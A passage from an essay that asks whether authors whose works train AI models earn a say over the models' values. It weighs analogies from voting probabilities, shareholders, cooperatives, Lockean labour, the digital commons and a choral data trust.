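Koh and colleagues also studied a dataset that many paid workers wrote for a language task. A worker's influence did not correlate with the number of examples they supplied, so a writers' union with twice as many books as another might not have twice the influence. The models were simple and far smaller than a chatbot, and the researchers showed mathematically that the close match need not hold in general. Their method can compare a union of novelists with a group of newspapers, but it offers no reason to group the texts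 that way rather than by language, subject or decade.

Vincent's answer to that question is sensible for negotiations but does not establish who is entitled to a say. If a thousand poets form a union, they can demand more from a company the next day, though their poems contribute no more than before. Dead authors cannot bargain, and neither can someone who posted anonymously on a forum in 2009. A publisher with expensive lawyers may get a say that its books do not justify. Vincent limits his claim to practical purposes such as markets and lawsuits, so this objection applies only to people who would treat bargaining power as proof of a moral right.

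A claim based on contribution needs a group whose works affected the values in question. For a chatbot's advice about frail parents, that group would probably include carers, nurses, advice columnists and people who wrote online about looking after their own parents. Many of them are anonymous and have no organisation to represent them. Bartz would be more likely to gain a say through a writers' union, which might bargain much better than that group could, even if most of its members had never written about dementia.

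## Whether a small contribution earns a small say or none

Suppose the objector is right that Andrea Bartz contributed almost nothing to a model by herself. The objection's fourth premise is that a negligible contribution gives nobody a claim to a say over the model's values, so she would get none. But someone could agree about how little she contributed and conclude that she has earned a very small say, of the kind democracies routinely give people.

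### One vote in 115 million

A novel of 130,000 tokens makes up about one part in 115 million of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. One vote has the same weight in an election with 115 million voters, somewhat fewer than the number who voted in recent US presidential elections.

An extra vote can change the winner only when the other votes are tied or within one vote of a tie. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, worked out how small the chance of this can be in a race between two candidates. Before the election, a forecaster can give a probability to every possible vote share. Ord assumes only that these probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall. The peak cannot be on both sides of the 50% mark, so on at least one side the probabilities never fall as the share approaches 50%. A tie is therefore at least as likely as the average result on that side.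 With *n* other voters, each side has about *n*/2 possible results, and their probabilities add up to at least *p*, the underdog's chance of winning. So

chance of casting the deciding vote ≥ *p* ÷ (*n*/2) = 2*p*/*n*

With 115 million other voters, the chance that one vote decides the election is at least 1 in 115 million if the candidates are evenly matched, and at least 1 in 575 million if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning.

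US presidential elections are more complicated because the result depends on who wins each state. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used polls from the week before the 2008 election to estimate that an average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. A Californian's vote is far less likely to decide the election, because one party can expect to win the state easily. Discussing Ord's argument in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) put the chance of a tie in California at much less than 1 in 20 million. Even a tie there would matter only if the national result depended on it.

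A negligible effect on an outcome does not cancel a person's right to a say in it. A Californian's vote is much less likely to decide a presidential election than a New Hampshire resident's, but both have the same right to vote.

The objector might answer that votes are worth something on average. Ord points out that the total benefit of electing the better candidate grows with the population, while the chance that one vote decides a close race shrinks at about the same rate, so a vote can be worth casting even in a huge electorate. A novel does not meet this standard, since removing it would raise a model's loss by only about a five-hundredth of an equal share. But Californians can still vote, even though a vote there does not meet the standard either.

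A more serious weakness in the comparison is that citizens do not earn their votes by changing the results of past elections. A woman who has backed the loser for forty years has the same vote as one who turned 18 last week, because both are citizens of the same country. The estimates are about the effect of a vote someone already has, whereas the creators' claim is about how someone gets a say. Elections therefore show that people can have a right to a tiny say, but not that a tiny contribution earns them that right.

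### Shareholders and cooperatives

Shareholders are a closer comparison, because people can get votes in a company by putting money into it. Someone who owns one of a company's 115 million shares usually gets one of 115 million votes, rather than none. A shareholder's votes also don't depend on whether her money made a difference. If a company raised $10 billion for a factory, it would have built the same factory without her $1,000, so her removal difference is zero, but she still gets her votes.

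The objector can reply that a small shareholder has votes because the company sold them to her. A bank that lends the company a billion dollars contributes much more but normally gets interest and no votes. A steel supplier gets paid but has no vote either. Many shareholders bought their shares from earlier owners and never gave the company any money. Companies can also give founders' shares more votes than other people's. Furendal's most extreme example is Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote and is also chair and chief executive. Contributing money gives someone a say only on terms the company has accepted, and Anthropic had no such agreement with Bartz.

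Giving contributors a say in proportion to their tokens would also produce strange results. The author of a ten-volume fantasy series would have more say than any living poet, and a shopping site with a separate page for each size of screw might have more say than the novelist.

In a typical consumer cooperative shop, a member who spends £200 a week gets a larger dividend than one who spends £10, but each has one vote, even though losing the second member would barely affect the shop's sales. An organisation can pay people in proportion to what they contribute without dividing power the same way, so even if Meta's lawyers were right about the price of a single book, that would not settle how much say its author should have.

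Some artists already run cooperatives, such as the TRANSFER Data Trust, which Perry and colleagues describe. It began when a gallery dissolved in 2023 and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive, with copies at other studios in case one fails. The trust shares out a commission on sales every year, and members vote each quarter on who should look after the collection. As in an election, though, these votes come with membership. The shopper who spends £10 also has a vote only because she joined.

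### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it, meaning how much the decision affects her interests. They hold that only people with a stake should have any power, but that even a small stake earns some. They think equal votes make sense in national elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in the result. They cite shareholder voting as an everyday case of unequal votes.

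One of their arguments is that such voting leads to better decisions. Suppose three people vote on whether to close a road at night. Closing it would benefit a woman whose bedroom overlooks the road by 5 units and harm two drivers by 1 unit each. With equal votes, the proposal loses by two to one, although it would do more good than harm. If each person's votes match her stake, it passes by five to two. Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved that weighting votes this way always selects the option with the greatest total benefit if everyone votes for her own interests. Their total can also give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off.

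This argument does not work for contributions. If the drivers had paid for most of the road and had votes in proportion, they would keep it open, and the three people together would be worse off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue that people should have more control over decisions that affect their own lives more. Bartz wrote *The Lost Night*, but that does not make a chatbot's advice about dementia affect her more than it affects her neighbour. Creators can adopt a similar principle, that a small contribution earns a small say, but they need a different reason for it.

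### A minimum worth counting

An objector could defend the fourth premise as a practical rule. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, describe two ways to share influence among the people a decision affects. One gives each person influence in proportion to how much the decision affects her, and the other gives an equal vote to everyone affected above some threshold. Fung (2013), in the chapter *The Principle of Affected Interests*, wrote that people should be able to influence organisations whose actions "regularly or deeply" affect them, which leaves out organisations that inconvenience them once. A similar threshold for contributions would exclude someone who contributed only a two-word comment under a recipe.

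Cost is a good reason to set a minimum contribution below which an author gets no say. If checking that a person wrote what she claims cost $10, checking 100 million people would cost $1 billion before anybody voted. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues more generally that public participation in AI design takes money and time, can produce worse decisions, and is not worth it, partly because AI does not itself coerce anyone. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reply that AI does coerce people in a broad sense, because they cannot opt out of the systems that hospitals, banks and courts now use. But they agree that participation is expensive, and they would involve representative groups instead of everybody.

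These costs are a reason not to send out 100 million ballots, but they do not prove that the recipients would have no claim. A lottery would avoid most of the expense. If a company drew a panel of 100 people from 10 million eligible authors, it would have to check only those 100. Each author would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a say that matters, instead of a vote too small to be worth counting.

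Where the threshold is set also matters. If a work qualified only when removing it would detectably change the model's general behaviour, almost no author would qualify, including the novelists who had together taught the model tact. Such a threshold would fail to separate serious claims from trivial ones, because it would exclude both Bartz and the person who commented on the recipe.

The fourth premise is false as a general rule, because people often have a right to a say even when it makes a negligible difference. A modest threshold can be reasonable, but it need not exclude someone who wrote whole books. However, most of the people in these comparisons had a say because they were members, had an agreement or would be affected by the decision, so the objector can still ask why contributing should earn a say at all.

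### Why contributing might earn a say

The objection's first premise is that a creator's claim to a say rests on what her work contributed, but even an enormous contribution often earns no say. A woman who donates a kidney to a stranger may have saved his life, but she gets no say over whether he takes up smoking. Creators need to explain why a model is different, and the size of the contribution matters in some of those explanations.

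The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that people own their labour, and that someone who mixes her labour with an unowned thing, for example by picking an apple, makes it hers as long as she leaves enough for others. Authors might say they mixed their labour into the model. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick challenged Locke's idea by asking whether he would own the sea if he poured a can of tomato juice into it and the juice spread evenly through the water, or whether he would have wasted his juice.

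A novel is a larger part of a training set than Nozick's juice is of the sea. If the novel is one part in 115 million, its share of an Olympic swimming pool would be about 22 millilitres, or a tablespoon and a half. More importantly, Nozick's sea was there before he arrived, whereas a training set consists entirely of contributions like Bartz's. If 115 million people each poured a tablespoon and a half of juice into an empty pool, the pool would contain nothing but juice, and it would seem odd to tell them all that they had wasted it. They might reasonably claim the pool together, which would give each person at most a tiny share.

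But Locke's argument can also favour the companies. Furendal considers the objection that AI developers are the ones who mix their labour with the data, by cleaning it, labelling it and training models on it. On this view, data is like a stream on which a company builds a hydroelectric plant. The company owns the electricity, and the water flows on for anyone else who wants to build a plant. Furendal replies that companies are using up an opportunity that will not come again, because AI-generated text is filling the internet and may spoil it as training data. Models have continued to improve quickly since he wrote that in 2024, which weakens this part of his reply.

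Locke also thought that labour gives things most of their value. If adding value earns ownership, the size of a person's claim depends on how much value they added, which is again a question about removal differences and Shapley values.

Desert, or what people deserve for what they have done, leads to a similar choice. If people deserve a say for what they achieved, one author deserves very little. If they deserve it for their effort, the size of their contribution does not matter, since Bartz worked just as hard on her novel whether a company trained its model on 10 billion tokens or 15 trillion. But a novelist who worked equally hard on a book that no company used would then deserve the same say, so the say would no longer depend on having contributed to the model. It is also unclear why either novelist should deserve power, since the kidney donor deserves a great deal, including gratitude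 and good medical care, but not control over the recipient.

Another possible basis for a say is that people who take a benefit owe something in return. Suppose a bank clerk takes a penny from each of 100 million accounts. No customer would notice the loss, but the clerk has taken a million dollars and owes each customer a penny. On this reasoning, a small benefit creates a small debt, which counts against the fourth premise. However, being owed a penny doesn't entitle a customer to help run the bank. An author whose work benefited a company can likewise ask for a fair share of the benefit, but would need a further argument to claim a say over the model's values.

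Shared ownership is the explanation that depends least on the size of a contribution. Furendal accepts much of what the objector says about individuals. He thinks some artists can identify their own influence on a model, but most people's data is worth practically nothing until someone combines it with other people's. He notes that most people who sell their data through specialist companies can earn only $5 to $15 a month. He concludes that society should treat training data as a digital commons, a resource everyone owns together, because models draw on all human culture in digital form, including the work of earlier generations.

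Furendal compares AI companies to landowners who fence off common land. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Paine argued that the earth belonged to everyone, so people who lost access to it should receive compensation. He proposed a grant for everybody at the age of 21, whether or not they had ever farmed. A claim based on the digital commons likewise does not depend on having written anything, so Bartz's claim is no stronger than that of someone who has written nothing.

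This argument avoids the objection completely, but it also removes the author's special standing. Creators could try to go further than Furendal and claim control as well as benefits, since villagers who share a pasture usually have some say over who grazes animals there. Even then, creators would have a say over the use of the text, and they would still need to explain why that say extends to the values of a model that a company built from the text.

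### Claims that do not depend on contribution

Authors whose work was used without their consent have a claim that doesn't depend on how much they contributed. A poet whose only haiku went into a training set without permission has the same kind of complaint as a novelist with 20 books. Whether authors consented can be disputed, as it was at the programming forum Stack Overflow. Its users had been answering one another's questions since 2008, and the company later sold AI developers access to the answers. Furendal reports that when contributors complained, the company pointed to terms of service that made the answers its property. He thinks users could reasonably object that they agreed to those terms without knowing that anyone would use their answers this way. But like the complaint about the stolen pint of water, this objection supports payment or withdrawal more directly than a say over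 a model's values.

Being affected by a model is a better basis for a say over its values than contributing to it. Zimmermann (2017) describes in *Economic Participation Rights and the All-Affected principle* the principle that a political community should give a vote to everyone whose interests its decisions affect in a morally significant way. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that the weight of each person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her. The daughter of the man with dementia would then have more say than a novelist over how a chatbot discusses care homes, while the novelist might have more say over whether it imitates living writers.

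A small say can be worth having even if it changes nothing. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that people have reason to want a hearing whether or not it improves the result, because being listened to is part of being treated as an equal. They cite an experiment in which groups could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. Participants thought the procedure fairer when they had this power, although 80% of the groups left the division as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may have thought it fairer because they came to trust the algorithm after finding that they could not improve on its answer.

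A say based on AI's effect on a person depends on how large that effect is, not on how much the person's work changed the model. A simple way to tell this kind of claim from one based on contribution is to imagine a second thriller writer whose books no AI company ever used. If chatbots flood the market with cheap thrillers, she may lose as many readers as Bartz does. Any say Bartz has because AI threatens her career belongs equally to this other writer, so it isn't based on Bartz's contribution to the model.

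### A say weighted by influence

If contributing earns a say, people still have to decide how much of a say each creator gets. Weighting it by measured influence fits the idea that a larger contribution earns more, but it would reward many things that have little to do with a claim to shape a model's values.

The artist Greg Rutkowski became well known in 2022 because image generators often imitated his style. According to Furendal, Rutkowski had for years uploaded high-quality fantasy pictures with detailed descriptions, which made them especially suitable for training. An equally good painter who never wrote captions would have had less influence, and so would have less say under a scheme that weights say by influence.

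Text would raise similar problems. Since models memorize passages that people copy often, J. K. Rowling might gain votes each time a fan quoted her online. A person who writes example answers or guiding documents for post-training probably has far more influence than any novelist, so much of the say would go to people the company already employs or instructs. If the company counted as a contributor too, and the model couldn't exist without it, a Shapley calculation could give it about 99.7% of the votes. The authors would share the other 0.3%, which could never change the result under majority rule. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give a smaller example, in which one person has one vote and three others have two each. Any two of those three have the four votes needed to win, so the first person can never change the result.

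Weighting votes by influence would also encourage people to write for models instead of readers. Volunteers who add animal-welfare facts to Wikipedia already have a reason to hope that models learn from their edits. If influence earned votes, a lobby that flooded the internet with slogans would shift the model's values once through the training data and again through its extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard influence as legitimate when listeners have considered someone's reasons and accepted them, but not when it comes from manipulation. Measuring influence on a model cannot separate the two, because a slogan repeated 10,000 times may score higher than a careful argument that appears once.

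The measurements are also too unreliable to be a basis for voting rights. Different methods rank the same texts very differently, changing the random seed can reorder a ranking almost completely, and owners can sometimes raise their scores by splitting up their data. If votes depended on these scores, an author might have 50 votes on one model and none on the next, even if she had written nothing new.

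### An equal say among contributors

Giving every contributor the same say would avoid these problems. Nobody would have to calculate Bartz's influence, and a company could not shrink her say by training on more text. But supporters of an equal say could no longer argue that some authors deserve more say because a model learned more from them.

Giving every contributor an equal vote also treats people who contributed almost nothing very differently from people who contributed nothing. Someone who left a two-word comment under a recipe would have a full vote, while a retired nurse who had cared for hundreds of people with dementia but never posted anything online would have none. If the amount people contributed doesn't matter, it is hard to see why the nurse should be denied a vote for lacking a two-word comment. Requiring a minimum contribution would exclude the commenter but still leave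 the nurse without a vote.

Without a threshold, the contributors to a large model would include much of the online population. Giving each of them an equal say would come close to giving everyone an equal say, which public ownership proposals such as Sanders's offer more directly. The people left out would mostly be those who write little online, such as young children and people without internet access, and a model's advice may affect them as much as anyone else.

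Equal votes also require a rule for authors whose books have trained many models, since a vote on each would give them more power overall than someone whose work trained only one. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object that two people equally affected by a decision could then have unequal votes on it, because one of them also votes in a more powerful country. The proposal could be similarly unfair to authors, because someone whose novel had trained ten companies' models would have less say over each model than someone whose novel had trained only one of them, unless she gave up her say over the other nine.

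### The Choral Data Trust

One group of artists has tried giving contributors a say without measuring anyone's influence. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst composed a songbook for a dataset that Serpentine built with 15 UK choirs. They visited and recorded each choir, and worked with researchers and engineers to train models for a 2024 exhibition in London. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers asked the singers what should happen to the recordings.

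In a survey answered by more than 100 choral singers, over 92% were interested in credit for their choir, but only 34% in credit for themselves. This is some evidence that people who make something together may want recognition as a group, though it may not apply to novelists, who put their names on their covers, because choral singers are used to blending in. Only 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their singing for the exhibition, while over 25% were uncomfortable with other people using the recordings to train one. Many of the singers therefore cared who would use their voices and for what purpose.

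A second poll asked people to vote on statements about licensing the recordings. Only 37 of the hundreds of singers took part, casting over 700 votes in total. They fell into three opinion groups, two of which opposed public sharing and commercial use, while the third was more permissive. Even so, about 80% of voters were interested in sharing the recordings for non-commercial projects that credited the choirs and kept the same licence terms. Ding and colleagues recommended a licence with similar terms and planned to use the results in negotiations with AI developers.

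Serpentine acts as a "trusted data intermediary", signing contracts on behalf of the project and enforcing the agreed terms. Solo singers can also authorise it to exercise their rights under data protection law. They have this extra protection because a recognisable voice is personal data, even if removing a soloist would leave the model sounding exactly the same.

The choirs have a limited say, mainly over who may use the recordings and on what terms. As Perry and colleagues point out, they do not control the resulting model. Even this limited say depended on conditions that people who wrote pretraining text do not have. The singers knew they were helping to train an AI model, belonged to choirs that could contact them, and had a data steward whose job included explaining the process to them. Even so, only 37 people voted on the licence. A company that wanted to consult the people who wrote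 its pretraining text would first have to find them, and many do not know they contributed.
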